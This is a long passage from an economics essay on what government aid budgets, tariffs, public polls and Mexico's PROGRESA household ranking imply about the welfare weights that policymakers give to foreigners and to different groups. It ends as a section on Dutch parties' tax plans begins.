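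Information from outside the budget can help, however. The relevant a is the share of aid the government expects to lose, so an audit would settle the matter only if ministers believed it, and what voters believe about waste is a separate question. But hardly anyone thinks that 99.95 per cent of aid disappears. Even if the government expected nine dollars in ten to disappear, as a severe critic of aid might, the implied weight on an Ethiopian would be only 0.005. Within the model, then, O'Neill's explanation is not enough on its own at any plausible level of waste. Kopczuk and colleagues nonetheless prefer to interpret their numbers as the level of waste a government must expect if it gives this little and values foreigners as much as its own citizens.

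A later paper, *Who's Afraid of Foreign Aid?* (Chong and Gradstein, 2006), cites the calculation as showing that citizens of rich countries give the welfare of people in poor countries 1/2000 as much weight as that of their own poor. This leaves out the possibility of waste and applies a figure for one donor and the poorest country in the sample to rich and poor countries in general.

In Chong and Gradstein's model, waste need not reduce aid at all. Voters get satisfaction from the total amount of aid that arrives, with each extra dollar adding less than the one before. Waste means that less of each dollar arrives, which is a reason to give less, but each dollar that does arrive adds more satisfaction, which is a reason to give more. If satisfaction grows with the logarithm of aid that arrives, the two effects cancel exactly. When a share ε gets through, log(ε × aid) = log ε + log(aid), and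 the first term is the same whatever the voter decides to give. Chong and Gradstein think the realistic case is close to this one, and point to earlier findings that donors do not withhold aid from corrupt governments. They find that the efficiency of the donor's own government matters more.

Waste matters more in the model by Kopczuk and colleagues because their donor cares about how well off the recipients are. Waste makes each dollar of aid deliver less, which is a reason to give less. It also leaves recipients poorer, which is a reason to give more, but this second effect is small because a few dollars of aid hardly change an Indian's total consumption. Which model suits American voters better depends on whether they want Indians to be less poor or want their country to have done its part.

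### How much the assumed aversion to inequality matters

There is another unknown in the calculation besides a and b. The authors had to choose v, and they chose 2 because it was the central value in earlier work on optimal taxation. They did not derive it from anything the US government had done. When they varied it, India's weight went from 0.0235 at v = 0.5 to 0.0035 at v = 2 and 0.0001 at v = 5. The same aid budget thus implies a weight of about 1/43 or of 1/10,000. (In the text of their sensitivity analysis they quote a much gentler fall, from 0.32 to 0.19, but those are weights in a world that already has the global tax.)

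A simplified example shows why the range is so wide. Take one average American who consumes $30,636 a year and one average Indian who consumes $449, and ignore waste, prices and decisions about work. Suppose that the social value of an extra dollar to someone who consumes c is proportional to 1/c^η. At η = 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the value of giving that person another dollar, and at η = 2 it cuts the value to a quarter. The weight at which the American government would be just unwilling to send a dollar to India is

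b = (449 / 30,636)^η.

| η | Implied weight on an Indian |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | about 1/8 |
| 1 | about 1/68 |
| 2 | about 1/4,700 |

The government's behaviour is the same in every row. The more an observer thinks a dollar is worth to a poor person, the more callous the government looks for keeping that dollar at home. An observer who thinks a dollar is worth the same to everybody (η = 0) would conclude that a government that sends India nothing treats Indians and Americans as equals.

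The paper's v is not quite the same as η, because v applies to utility, which in the model already rises less than in proportion to consumption. With hours of work held fixed, the paper's calibration gives η = 0.63 + 0.37v, or about 1.37 in the central case. The simple formula then gives 1/325 for India, against 1/286 in the full model. So in the central case, two consumption figures and an exponent reproduce most of the result of the 118-country simulation. The match is poorer at v = 5 because prices matter more there.

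We might estimate the exponent, v, from how a government treats its own citizens, since a country that taxes its rich heavily to help its poor shows some aversion to inequality. The model's calibration assumes that every country taxes income at 30 per cent. In the model, a US government with v = 0.5 would choose exactly that rate, while one with v = 2 would choose 36 per cent. If the true US rate is near 30 per cent, consistency favours the lower v, which makes India's weight nearly seven times the central figure. I would not rely on this much, since the 30 per cent is a simplifying assumption, and American taxes reflect lobbying and history as well as values.

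### What happens when the aid budget changes

Strictly, the weights in the paper's tables are those at which the United States would be just about to give its first dollar of aid, because the simulation behind them has each country taxing for itself, with no money crossing borders. Treating actual aid of $33 a head as zero introduces little error, but it means that the size of the aid budget hardly affects the weights.

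Suppose, in the simplified example, that the United States doubled its 1998 aid of $8.8 billion and gave the whole increase to India. Each Indian would get about $9 more, raising consumption from $449 to $458. The implied weight would rise from 1/68 to 1/67 at η = 1, and from about 1/4,660 to 1/4,470, or 4 per cent, at η = 2. By the same logic, even the American aid cut of 2025 would barely change the weight. Moving η from 1 to 2 changes it by a factor of 68.

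In this example, a small change in the weight a government places on Indians implies a large change in aid. At η = 1, a government with a weight of 1/68 would give nothing. A government with a weight of 1/50 would give until Indians consumed a fiftieth of what Americans do, which would take about $560 from each American, 17 times the real figure. Every aid budget between nothing and $560 a head therefore corresponds to a weight between 1/68 and 1/50.

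This makes the measure useless for ranking donors. Denmark gave around 1 per cent of its income, ten times the American share. But dividing the paper's US weight for Ethiopia by its US weight for Denmark (0.0005 by 1.41) gives a Danish weight on Ethiopians of about 0.00035, which is lower than the American one. The weight for Portugal, a much poorer donor, is about 0.0018. In the model, an extra dollar does less good in Denmark than in the United States and more good in Portugal, so keeping a dollar at home implies a lower weight on foreigners for Denmark, and the amount Denmark gives does not offset this. A comparison of generosity has to use the aid itself, as a share of income or per head. The implied weight measures how far a donor is from treating foreigners like its own citizens, and every donor is very far from doing so unless η is close to zero.

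Kopczuk and colleagues note three limits of their model. Its flat tax cannot direct aid to the poorest people within a poor country. If donors have better ways of reaching them, a dollar of aid does more good than the model allows, and the implied weights should be lower still. The model also covers a single period, so it misses aid's effects on schooling, investment and later growth. Including these could move the weights in either direction, depending on whether aid helps or harms growth. Finally, the model assumes that each recipient government taxes and spends as well as it can for its people. Some governments do not, and for them the model overstates the good that a dollar would do.

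Another assumption is that the donor gives to raise welfare abroad. Much American aid had other purposes, as its concentration on Egypt and Israel suggests. If some of the $33 bought influence, less of it reflected concern for foreigners, but for the reasons above this would hardly change the implied weight either. Kopczuk and colleagues published the study in the *European Economic Review* in 2005 as *The Limitations of Decentralized World Redistribution*.

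### A weight from tariffs

Tariffs, which nearly every government has, give a figure that looks very different. In *A World Trading System For Whom?*, Adão, Becko and colleagues (2025) infer from tariffs that countries on average value a dollar that goes to foreigners at 75 cents.

Their method rests on an old argument about trade. When a large country taxes an import, it buys less of it, the world price falls, and foreign sellers end up bearing part of the tax. A purely selfish government would set each tariff at the level t° that gets the most out of this effect. A government that also counts the foreigners' losses would stop sooner. If it values each dollar lost abroad at β dollars at home, and other countries have no tariffs, its best choice is

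t = (1 − β) t°.

So if the selfish tariff were 40 per cent and the actual one 10 per cent, β would be 0.75. The full version allows for other countries' tariffs and gives each pair of countries its own β. *A World Trading System For Whom?* estimates the weights from 2001 tariffs on 5,113 products among 28 trading partners. It uses a model of the world economy to calculate t° and who gains and loses from each tariff. An earlier version of the paper put the average discount on foreigners at 19 per cent instead of 25, which gives some idea of how much the estimate depends on the details.

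The weights of 0.75 and 0.0035 differ mostly because they are in different units. The tariff weight is the value of a dollar abroad relative to a dollar at home, while the aid weight is the value of a foreigner's welfare relative to an equal amount of welfare at home. The aid calculation assumes that the donor values its last dollar of aid, after waste, exactly as much as a dollar spent at home, so the aid weight in dollar terms is 1. If the United States applied the average tariff weight to India, its weight on an Indian's welfare would be 0.75 times 0.0035, or about 0.0026, a little lower than the figure from aid. A government that valued a dollar in every foreign country at 75 cents would have no reason to give any aid.

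Adão and colleagues call the 0.75 "as-if" altruism because a selfish government may also keep its tariffs low, to obey trade rules or avoid retaliation, so the figure doesn't measure how much governments care. They show that a government with no concern for foreigners would behave as if β were 1 under a rule, modelled on those of the World Trade Organization, that stops it from using tariffs to shift world prices in its favour. They also find that countries which put high weights on others tend to receive high weights in return, even among countries outside the organisation. In their simulations, every country loses if it stops counting its partners' losses and the partners respond in kind, so even a selfish government has reason to act considerately. A very poor country has few ways to retaliate against a donor that cuts its aid.

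## What Americans say about foreign aid and what they believe about it

Pollsters can ask people about their values directly instead of inferring them from the government's budget, but Americans' answers about foreign aid conflict with one another. Many people say that the government gives too much, then name an ideal amount several times larger than what it gives.

### Too much, compared with what?

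In February 2025 the Trump administration was dismantling the US Agency for International Development (USAID), the main American aid agency. KFF's *Two Thirds Believe Dissolving USAID Will Lead to More Illness and Death* (2025), a poll of 1,322 adults by a health policy research organisation, found that on average they thought foreign aid took 26 per cent of the federal budget. The true share was about 1 per cent, and only 11 per cent guessed that or less. At first, 58 per cent said aid had been too high before Trump took office. That fell to 34 per cent after the pollsters told them the true share.

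Americans have long overestimated foreign aid's share of the federal budget. *Budgetary Illusions*, a Florida State University brief (Goldberg and Woodworth, 2026), collects polls going back to 1963, when a large majority already believed that aid took more than a tenth of the budget. In surveys from the last three decades that asked for a figure, the median guess was usually 20 to 25 per cent. People with college degrees guessed 10 to 15 per cent, which is still at least ten times too high.

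Some of the error reflects general trouble with percentages. Pollsters usually ask about aid alone, so respondents don't have to make their guesses for all programmes add up to 100 per cent. When the polling firm YouGov made people do this in 2013, their average estimate for aid fell to 7 per cent, compared with an actual share of 0.9 per cent. The same respondents put Social Security, the public pension scheme, at 11 per cent when it took 24. They overstated small programmes and understated large ones, so a respondent who says "20 per cent" may mean little more than "a lot".

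Many Americans still wanted foreign aid cut after the government had cut it. In June 2025, 56 per cent thought aid spending was too high, according to AP-NORC's *Few want spending reductions on federal benefit programs* (2025). In February 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 49 per cent wanted to decrease aid and 21 per cent wanted to increase it. In YouGov's March poll, those figures were 42 and 24 per cent.

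Two other polls show that these answers are only loosely related to the amount spent. YouGov's *Foreign Aid* (2025) asked Americans in February of that year whether their government gave developing countries too much aid, and 46 per cent said yes. American aid then fell from 72 billion dollars in fiscal 2024 to 47 billion in fiscal 2025, according to The Straits Times' *A year after USAID shutdown, Americans still back foreign development aid* (2026). When YouGov's *Foreign Aid* (2026) repeated the question a year later, 45 per cent still said "too much". Some people did respond to the cuts, as the share answering "too little" rose from 11 to 20 per cent, mostly because more Democrats gave that answer. But many of the "too much" answers seem to express a view of aid in general rather than of the amount given.

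Many people may also have missed the change. In KFF's *Public Views on Foreign Aid and Global Health Spending* (2026), a poll taken that April, 36 per cent said they did not know enough to say whether the administration had cut aid. The share who wanted the United States to take a leading or major role in improving health in developing countries fell from 50 to 45 per cent in a year, largely because of a drop among Democrats, and was the lowest since KFF began asking in 2016. A wish to save money does not easily explain the fall, because most respondents thought the administration's changes had harmed the health of people in poor countries.

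In the 2026 *Foreign Aid* poll, 45 per cent said that the government gave too much aid, and 76 per cent said that it should help foreign countries after disasters. At least a fifth of respondents must therefore have said both. Someone can consistently approve of disaster relief and want less aid in total. The polls on spending seldom ask what people would give up for the things they approve of. In February 2026, majorities wanted the government to spend more on veterans, pensions, health care and the American poor, while 50 per cent wanted it to collect less tax and 19 per cent wanted it to collect more.

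### Which answer is the preference?

For *Americans on Foreign Aid* (2025), the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation asked 1,160 adults how much of the budget went to aid and how much should. The median guess was 20 per cent, which is lower than the average in other polls. At a Brookings (2025) event, a speaker for the programme defended the median as the better guide to what most people believe. The median preferred share was 10 per cent, or 5 per cent among Republicans. Eighty-nine per cent of respondents, including 84 per cent of Republicans, wanted to spend at least 1 per cent of the budget on aid. Goldberg and Woodworth's long series also shows a typical preference of about 10 per cent, but it has no figures for preferred shares after 2010.

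Consider a respondent who gives both median answers. She believes that aid takes 20 per cent of the budget and wants it to take 10, so she tells a pollster that the government spends too much. Her answers have at least two meanings. She may have a level in mind and want aid to be 10 per cent of the budget. Or she may want to change aid by a proportion, in this case to halve it, and have named 10 because it is half of 20. If p is the share she believes aid takes, d is the share she wants and a is the actual share, then

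preferred share = d on the first reading, and a × d/p on the second.

With p = 20, d = 10 and a = 1, the first reading gives 10 per cent and the second gives 0.5. The federal budget in fiscal 2024 was 6.93 trillion dollars, so this respondent wants to spend about 690 billion dollars on aid under the first reading and about 35 billion under the second. The larger sum is almost four times what all 34 donors on the Development Assistance Committee gave in 2025. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) estimates that using cash transfers to cut extreme poverty to 1 per cent of the world's population would cost less than half that sum each year.

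Steven Kull, who directs the Maryland programme, takes something close to the first view. In *Large Bipartisan Majorities Oppose Deep Cuts to Foreign Aid* (2025), he explains that people who ask for reductions are cutting from an amount they have imagined, and that large majorities support the actual amount. He is surely right that they are cutting from an imagined amount, but if respondents meant their preferred shares literally, only the 11 per cent who named less than 1 per cent should have objected when they learned that aid takes 1 per cent. In KFF's poll, 34 per cent objected.

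The same doubt arises from Goldberg and Woodworth's figures for people who first said "too much" and then heard aid's true share of the budget. In recent years a clear majority kept their answer, and most of the others switched to "about right". Somebody who truly wanted aid to take a tenth of the budget would have switched to "too little". The second reading also fails, because people who wanted to halve aid whatever its size would have had no reason to switch, yet some respondents did. Some may also have kept their answer because they had given it a minute earlier and did not want to look inconsistent.

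The answer people give after learning the true share is the best evidence of their preference. A preference about spending ranks different amounts, and someone who thinks the present amount is twenty times its actual size cannot tell which amounts she is ranking. When an uninformed respondent says "too much", her answer mixes her values with her beliefs, much as a budget mixes a government's values with its expectations about waste. The 10 per cent figure is worse evidence, because it comes from someone who has just badly misjudged the current amount. Even the informed answer leaves out what she would give up for aid, and most voters do not hold that informed opinion when they vote.

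Much of the disagreement over foreign aid is not about the facts, since it remains after people learn aid's true share of the federal budget. When KFF told poll respondents the figure, 50 per cent of Republicans still said the country spent "too much", compared with 15 per cent of Democrats. In 2000, Democrats and Republicans who first said "too much" were about equally likely to keep that view after hearing the figure. By 2025, according to Goldberg and Woodworth, 62 per cent of the Republicans who first said "too much" kept that view, compared with 34 per cent of the Democrats.

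### Correcting the number and making the case

KFF's pollsters gave respondents one fact. In June 2026, the polling firm Echelon Insights gave 2,022 likely voters much more information and reported a large rise in support for aid. It ran the poll for the Rockefeller Foundation, which favours restoring American aid. The foundation's *An American Perspective on Foreign Aid* (2026) reports that 54 per cent of respondents were favourable towards aid at the start, 63 per cent after reading about its cost and what it had achieved, and 70 per cent after a series of arguments for it. The poll cannot show that the whole rise came from learning that aid was 1 per cent of the budget, although a summary above the story in The Straits Times says it did, because respondents were told about the cost and the benefits together. The poll also had no control group that answered the same questions without the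 information.

The last step of the rise is especially hard to interpret because people seem to find most well-written arguments convincing. At least 68 per cent of respondents found each argument in the poll convincing. In the Maryland survey, where people heard both sides, two thirds found it convincing that the United States has a moral responsibility to help poor countries, and nearly eight in ten found it convincing that problems at home matter more. An advocate who tests only favourable arguments will therefore see support go up.

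A yes to another of the Rockefeller Foundation's questions could mean support for either raising or cutting aid, depending on how much respondents thought the country already spent. Before revealing aid's true share of the budget, Echelon asked whether respondents would support setting it at 2 per cent, and seven in ten said yes. The foundation presents this as support for doubling aid, which it was for respondents who knew the true share. But 35 per cent had just guessed that aid took at least 20 per cent of the budget, and any of them who said yes were agreeing to what they believed was a cut of at least 90 per cent.

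Knowing the true share of the budget that goes to aid appears to matter a lot, even without hearing a case for aid. Goldberg and Woodworth estimate that about 36 per cent of people who already believe aid takes 1 per cent of the budget say the country spends too much, compared with 63 per cent of those who believe it takes 60 per cent. The 36 per cent is close to the 34 per cent that KFF found after telling all its respondents the true share, which makes it less likely that they were changing their answers to please the interviewer. These comparisons are rough, because people who know the share are more often college graduates and may differ in other ways. None of the surveys randomly assigned people to hear the share, the case for aid, both or neither, which would separate the two effects.

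Hearing arguments from both sides seems to change opinion little. The Maryland researchers told people how many dollars went to each of six kinds of aid, gave them the case for and against, and asked what should happen to the spending. Between 56 per cent (humanitarian relief and economic development) and 67 per cent (education) wanted to keep or raise it. That is about the same as the two thirds who did not say "too much" in KFF's poll after hearing the number but no arguments. A one-sided case may change opinion more. Echelon's respondents rated a list of programmes such as disaster relief and disease prevention, and considered a proposal to spend twice as much, before they were told the 1 per cent figure. After that, 78 per cent called it about right or too low and only 12 per cent too high.

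### Beliefs about waste

Kopczuk, Slemrod and Yitzhaki's calculation from the aid budget could not distinguish low concern for foreigners from an expectation that most aid would be lost. Polls may offer some evidence of that expectation. In a 2026 KFF survey, 46 per cent of voters said there was "a lot" of fraud in foreign aid programmes, and News From The States puts the share who saw at least some fraud at 79 per cent. The think tank Third Way found that 85 per cent of Republicans, 72 per cent of independents and 68 per cent of Democrats regard aid as wasteful.

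None of these questions measures what share of aid money respondents think is lost. A voter who expects a tenth to be lost and one who expects nine tenths to be lost could both answer "a lot", but the implied weight on a foreigner would differ ninefold between them. The Maryland survey came closer, since three in four respondents found it convincing that waste and corruption leave very little for the people who need aid most. But more than seven in ten found it convincing that studies have proved this claim false, so at least four in ten must have found both claims convincing.

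People who expect waste in a programme don't necessarily want to cut it, either. The same share of voters, 46 per cent, saw a lot of fraud in military and defence contracts, yet Americans in February 2026 were more likely to want higher defence spending than lower. For Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes, 40 per cent saw a lot of fraud and 59 per cent wanted to spend more. People may also call a programme wasteful because they already dislike it. In Third Way's poll, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to see waste in defence (75 per cent against 57), while Republicans were more likely to see it in aid. If dislike shapes these answers, they are not independent evidence of what people expect aid to achieve.

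### Other donor countries

People in other donor countries also overestimate aid. Kaufmann, McGuirk and Vicente (2019), in *Foreign aid preferences and perceptions in donor countries*, analysed surveys of almost 90,000 people in 24 donor countries between 2005 and 2008. Respondents were asked what share of national income their country gave in aid and what share it should give. Actual aid averaged 0.37 per cent, perceived aid 2.65 per cent and desired aid 3.14 per cent. The average respondent therefore believed that aid was about seven times its real size and still wanted more. The gap between desired and perceived aid shrank from more than a percentage point in 2005 to almost nothing in 2008.

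The two readings of a preferred share also give different results here. If the answers are taken literally, citizens wanted aid to be more than four times the United Nations target of 0.7 per cent of national income. If citizens instead wanted to raise aid by the ratio of 3.14 to 2.65, they wanted about 0.44 per cent, well below the target.

In the study's regression, which compared people in the same country and year, those who believed aid was one percentage point higher wanted it to be 0.41 points higher. If people wanted a fixed level of aid whatever they believed about current aid, that figure would be zero. If they wanted to raise current aid by nearly a fifth, it would be about 1.2. The actual figure lies between these two readings, as the American evidence would suggest. Even 0.41 may overstate the effect of beliefs, because people who tend to give high percentages will do so on both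 questions.

Kaufmann and colleagues rank countries by support for aid, adjusting for misperception by multiplying the median desired share by actual aid and dividing by perceived aid. This treats desired aid as a proportion of perceived aid. Sweden, Denmark, Norway, Luxembourg and Iceland rank as the strongest supporters, and the United States is among the five weakest. However, if citizens everywhere wanted exactly what they believed their country gave, the index would equal actual aid, and Swedes would rank above Americans only because their government spent more. The index is therefore a poor test of whether governments follow their citizens, because it includes government spending in the measure of what citizens want.

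### Votes and donations

Public opinion about aid is only weakly linked to aid budgets. In most of Kaufmann and colleagues' comparisons between countries, the amount of aid the median citizen wanted did not predict what the government gave, although it did among the more democratic countries. Lobbying predicted aid better. Governments gave less where business executives reported more bribery, political donations and favouritism, and a typical difference between countries in lobbying was associated with a difference in aid of about 0.37 per cent of national income. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that richer people want less aid and have more means to influence politicians. The evidence is suggestive at best, because it covers only two dozen countries, which differ in many other ways. A simpler explanation is that few people follow the subject. The third of Americans who could not say whether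 their government had cut aid had no basis for rewarding or punishing it for doing so.

People can also give their own money abroad, without relying on politicians. Kaufmann and colleagues used a survey question about the share of household income that people had given over the past year to help developing countries, though people may overstate what they give. Households reported giving less in countries whose governments gave more, with each extra percentage point of official aid associated with 0.64 points less of household income. This does not seem to be because people feel their taxes have already done the job, since those who believed that their government gave more reported giving slightly more themselves, by 0.09 points for each extra point. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that charities with government grants do less fundraising, so fewer people are asked to give. If so, a Swede's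 small donation is partly a result of Sweden's large aid budget, not a sign of indifference to poor countries.

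## Whom Mexico's PROGRESA anti-poverty programme favoured

The American aid budget could not show how much the government values an Ethiopian, because the answer depended on how much good officials expected the money to do. A randomised trial measured how much good the money did in PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that gave cash to poor families. In *What Do Policies Value?*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) use the trial to study why the programme put some households ahead of others. A group can come first because its members gain more from the money, or because the same gain counts for more when it goes to them.

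PROGRESA ranked indigenous households well above others. The ranking alone doesn't show whether this was ethnic favouritism or whether these families were ranked higher because they gained the most from the cash.

### How the programme chose households

The Mexican government launched PROGRESA in 1997. It paid families an average of 197 pesos a month, about 20 US dollars at the time, if they visited a doctor regularly, sent their children to school regularly, or both. Around 99 per cent of enrolled households met the conditions.

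Officials first chose poor villages and then gave each household in them a poverty score. To build the score, they classified households as poor or not poor by income per head and looked for the combination of traits, such as housing materials, occupation, family structure and indigenous language, that best predicted the classification. They presented the list of eligible households at a meeting in each village, and a few households changed status as a result.

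The government phased the programme in, and for 506 villages it decided at random which would start first. Households in 320 villages joined in the summer of 1998, while those in the other 186 waited until 2000. Because the order was random, differences between the two groups' eligible households in November 1999 measure the programme's effects. On average, it raised monthly consumption by about 16 per cent and reduced illness among young children by 0.165 days per child. It had almost no average effect on missed school days.

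The main analysis covers 7,767 households with at least one child aged five or under and another aged 6 to 16. Nearly all qualified for the same payment, so differences in cost do not explain why one household ranked above another.

### From a ranking to a set of weights

Björkegren and colleagues first estimate how much each household would gain from the programme, using a regression on the trial data that lets the effect vary with household traits such as income, whether the head is indigenous, and the number of women aged 20 to 34. This gives a predicted change in consumption, child sickness and missed school for every household. Indigenous households had much larger gains in consumption.

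Next, they write down what it is worth to serve a household:

value = w × (b₁ × consumption gain + b₂ × change in sick days + b₃ × change in missed school days + 1).

Here w is the household's welfare weight, which can depend on income, household size, and the head's age, schooling and indigenous status. The b's measure how much each outcome matters and are the same for everyone. The 1 is the value of giving a household the money, regardless of what happens to the three outcomes, and it sets the unit for the b's.

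Finally, they search for the values of w and b that make the actual ranking most probable under the noisy choice rule. The rule gives the chance that the top household would beat all the others, then the chance that the second would beat all those left, and so on down the list.

A group can come first and still have the lower weight. Suppose, for example, that the consumption gain multiplied by its b is worth 2 for a household in group A and 0.5 for one in group B. With the constant of 1 added, serving the household from A is worth 3 times its weight, and serving the one from B is worth 1.5 times its weight. Let group B's weight be 1. If group A's weight were also 1, the two values would differ by 1.5, and the noisy choice rule (with β = 1) would put the household from A ahead in 82 per cent of such pairs.

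Now suppose the household from A comes first in only 69 per cent of pairs. The gap is then 0.8, so serving that household must be worth 2.3. Group A's weight is therefore 2.3 / 3, or 0.77. An observer who ignored the gains would set both brackets to 1 and conclude that the weight was 1.8.

In the example we knew what a gain was worth, but in practice we have to infer that from the ranking too. If every trait that affects a household's gain could also affect its weight, the weights alone could explain any ranking, even with all the b's at zero. Björkegren and colleagues therefore assume that some traits change what a household gains without changing the weight the government gives it. Economists call this assumption an exclusion restriction.

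The weights exclude fine details of age and sex, such as the number of men over 55. Two households can match on all five traits that are in the weights, yet differ in these details in a way that predicts a larger consumption gain for one of them. If households with larger predicted gains tend to rank higher, the ranking is consistent with valuing consumption gains. The assumption that these details don't affect rank in other ways is doubtful here. Officials used family structure to predict poverty, so a household's make-up could have raised its rank by signalling need.

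### The implied weights

The table below shows the paper's weights as multiples, converted from the logarithms it reports. A multiple of 1 means the trait makes no difference. The last column comes from the economists' 2023 survey of Mexican residents. Brackets show 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Trait | Weight if gains are ignored | Implied weight | Residents' stated weight |
|---|---|---|---|
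| Indigenous head | 1.83 | 0.84 (0.80 to 0.96) | 1.07 (1.06 to 1.07) |
| Income twice as high | 0.85 | 0.88 (0.85 to 0.91) | 0.95 (0.83 to 1.09) |
| One more member | 1.12 | 1.11 (1.09 to 1.13) | 1.02 (0.98 to 1.05) |
| Head ten years older | 0.82 | 0.85 (0.81 to 0.90) | 1.04 (1.02 to 1.05) |
| Head finished middle school | 0.37 | 0.48 (0.39 to 0.61) | 0.94 (0.91 to 0.97) |

PROGRESA's ranking of households, taken alone, seemed to give an indigenous household 1.83 times the weight of a similar non-indigenous one. That weight falls to 0.84 once the calculation includes how much households gained from the programme. (The paper gives this as 17.4 per cent lower, which treats the logarithm as a percentage.) Indigenous households gained so much that a programme that weighted everyone equally would have ranked them even higher.

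The ranking also implies extra weight on poorer, larger and less educated households, and these results change little when the economists vary their assumptions. Officials built the score to find poor people, and education helps predict income, so the extra weight on less educated households does not show that officials disapproved of schooling. The weight on larger households may have the same explanation, since the score started from income per head.

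The result for indigenous households is much less secure. Their implied weight rises above 1 if the calculation uses consumption in pesos instead of its logarithm. With the logarithm, as with the assumed aversion to inequality in the American aid calculation, the same money counts as a larger benefit to a poorer household, so less of that household's high rank is attributed to its welfare weight.

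The weight also rises above 1 when the economists use only the decision on who was eligible, though the interval nearly includes 1, which would mean no preference. This version uses less information, but it relies on the decision that determined who could join. About 86 per cent of the households in the sample were eligible, and their ranking within that group did not affect whether they could join, so an official who wanted to help indigenous families had little reason to care where they ranked among the eligible.

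Earlier drafts reached different conclusions. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2021), in *(Machine) Learning what Policymakers Value*, estimated that indigenous households gained less than others and had a higher implied weight, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no difference. That draft estimated the gains with a causal forest, a machine-learning method. The final paper gets similar results with either a causal forest or an ordinary regression, so other changes, such as a narrower sample and the switch from pesos to logarithms, probably explain more of the reversal than the choice of method does.

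In 2022 the economists claimed that PROGRESA had given indigenous households a lower weight. The published abstract says only that the programme "did not actually assign them a higher welfare weight". Even that is slightly too strong, because the weight exceeds 1 in two versions. The evidence better supports the finding that the ranking greatly exaggerates any favour, because much of the priority given to indigenous households matches their larger gains.

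### How the programme valued outcomes

The estimated b is 6.07 for consumption (interval 4.04 to 7.19), −0.48 for a missed school day (−1.33 to −0.03) and −0.05 for a sick day (−0.52 to 0.56). On these estimates, about 55 per cent of the programme's value came from handing over the transfer, 45 per cent from higher consumption, and less than 1 per cent from health and schooling.

For an outcome that families choose, such as how much of the money to consume, b measures how far the programme's valuation departs from theirs. A family that spends as it thinks best gets as much from the last peso it saves as from the last peso it consumes. An official who shared its priorities would care only that it had more money, which the constant already covers, and would give no extra credit for consumption. The value of 6.07 therefore implies that PROGRESA's design gave consumption more weight than the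 families did, which economists call paternalism.

*The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026), a VoxDev article by the three economists, suggests that designers may have worried that parents spent too little on their children, and so favoured households that would consume the transfer over those that would save it. A simpler explanation is that officials wanted to reach the neediest households, and that consumption also rose most in those households.

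Björkegren and colleagues warn that if a government cares about need, and the available data measure need imperfectly, the method can make that concern look like a wish to raise consumption. This error is more likely because the poverty score uses family structure. It would also affect the result for indigenous households, since their implied weight rises above 1 when the economists assume a much lower value for consumption.

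The health and education of poor children get little weight in the analysis, although PROGRESA's policy documents named both as aims. The analysis covers only how households were ranked, and the government also pursued those aims by requiring school attendance and visits to the doctor. Selecting households for their schooling gains would also have worked against the aim of relieving poverty. The economists estimate that a programme that valued only school attendance would have put richer and smaller households first.

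### What the officials could have known

The government ranked households before it started paying them, and the trial measured the gains afterwards. The implied weights are therefore those of a hypothetical official who knew the trial's results in advance. Real officials may have meant to favour indigenous families but underestimated how much those families would gain, and so produced a ranking that now appears to give them no extra weight. Björkegren and colleagues accept that mistaken beliefs can have this effect, and suggest that policymakers use the results to correct a policy that does not match their values.

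The confidence intervals account for imprecision in the measured gains and for the choice of households in the data, but not for this uncertainty. A single formula produced nearly all of the ranking, so the 7,767 positions are closer to one decision than to thousands of separate ones. The "noise" in the model includes everything else in the formula, such as housing materials, so it is unlikely to be mostly carelessness by officials.

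Anything missing from the model can distort the weights. The method assumes that the programme did not affect an omitted outcome or that officials did not value it, so it leaves out the benefits of any long-term investments that families made with the cash. If officials discriminated by race and an analyst left race out, the bias could appear as a preference about income. Families who got the money also shared some of it with neighbours who did not, and the trial can measure only the average amount of sharing. If indigenous families shared more than others, giving them money did more good than calculated, and their implied weight should be even lower.

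### What Mexican residents said

In the 2023 survey, 429 residents of Mexico indicated which households a programme of this kind should favour. They completed multiple price lists, each a series of choices whose terms change step by step. The point at which a respondent switches from one option to the other shows where they are indifferent. The median respondent gave indigenous households a weight of 1.07, meaning they were indifferent between 100 pesos for an indigenous household and 107 pesos for another household.

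Björkegren and colleagues describe the residents' weights as similar to those implied by the ranking. The direction is the same for income, household size and education, but the magnitudes often differ. Residents gave a household 6 per cent less weight if its head had finished middle school, while the ranking implied 52 per cent less. Residents' answers on income and household size are also consistent with no preference. Their weights tended in the opposite direction from the ranking's for older heads and indigenous households, and the VoxDev article describes the difference over indigenous households as a mismatch that future policy could correct.

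To value the outcomes, the survey asked respondents how a household would choose between an outcome and cash, and then how much society should value that outcome compared with how much the household's decision-maker does. The economists rescaled these answers to match the average size of the implied weights, so only the proportions are comparable. Relative to consumption, residents' weight on a missed school day was about 3.2 times the programme's. They also gave clear weight to a sick day, for which the programme's weight was close to zero. In separate questions, they tended to support paternalism towards parents.

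The economists also calculate what would have happened if the residents' values had determined the ranking. Average consumption would have been about 1.4 per cent higher, with slightly less illness and missed school. VoxDev presents the similarity between these outcomes and the real programme's as a sign of agreement. But this similarity is poor evidence of shared values, because even rankings that gave weight only to consumption, only to schooling or only to health would have produced average consumption within 2.5 per cent of one another.

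Agreement about income is a weak test, since most people asked about an anti-poverty programme would probably want it to favour the poor. Researchers also surveyed residents a quarter of a century after the programme began, and did not survey the officials who designed the score. If the implied weights are right, the survey can show where the ranking departs from what residents said they wanted, but it cannot show whether the weights are right. To check that, researchers would need to apply the method to people whose values they already knew from another source.

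The 2003 version of the programme came closer to the residents' answers. When the government expanded PROGRESA that year, it changed the score to move older and smaller households up the list. Under the new score, the implied weight on an indigenous household was 1.06, with an interval from just above 1 to 1.22, and doubling a household's income multiplied its weight by 0.95. Both figures almost match the survey, though the new score still implied far less weight on educated households than residents wanted. The government may have meant to move towards public opinion, but the indigenous weight could also have shifted as a side effect of changes that officials made to the formula for other reasons.

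## What Dutch parties' tax plans implied about rich and poor

Dutch political parties tell voters whom they want to help, and they publish tax plans detailed enough to calculate the weights they implicitly give to rich and poor. Their stated values and implied weights are therefore easier to compare than those of PROGRESA's officials.

Before every national election since 1986, the major parties have voluntarily sent their proposals to CPB, the official Dutch bureau for economic policy analysis. These proposals are still only statements, but they are as detailed as a budget. CPB works out how each programme would affect the budget, the economy and household incomes, and it stops parties from promising unfunded tax cuts. The results feature in campaign debates, and the winners use them as the starting point for coalition talks. Election programmes had already included 92 per cent of the measures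 in the 2012 coalition agreement.

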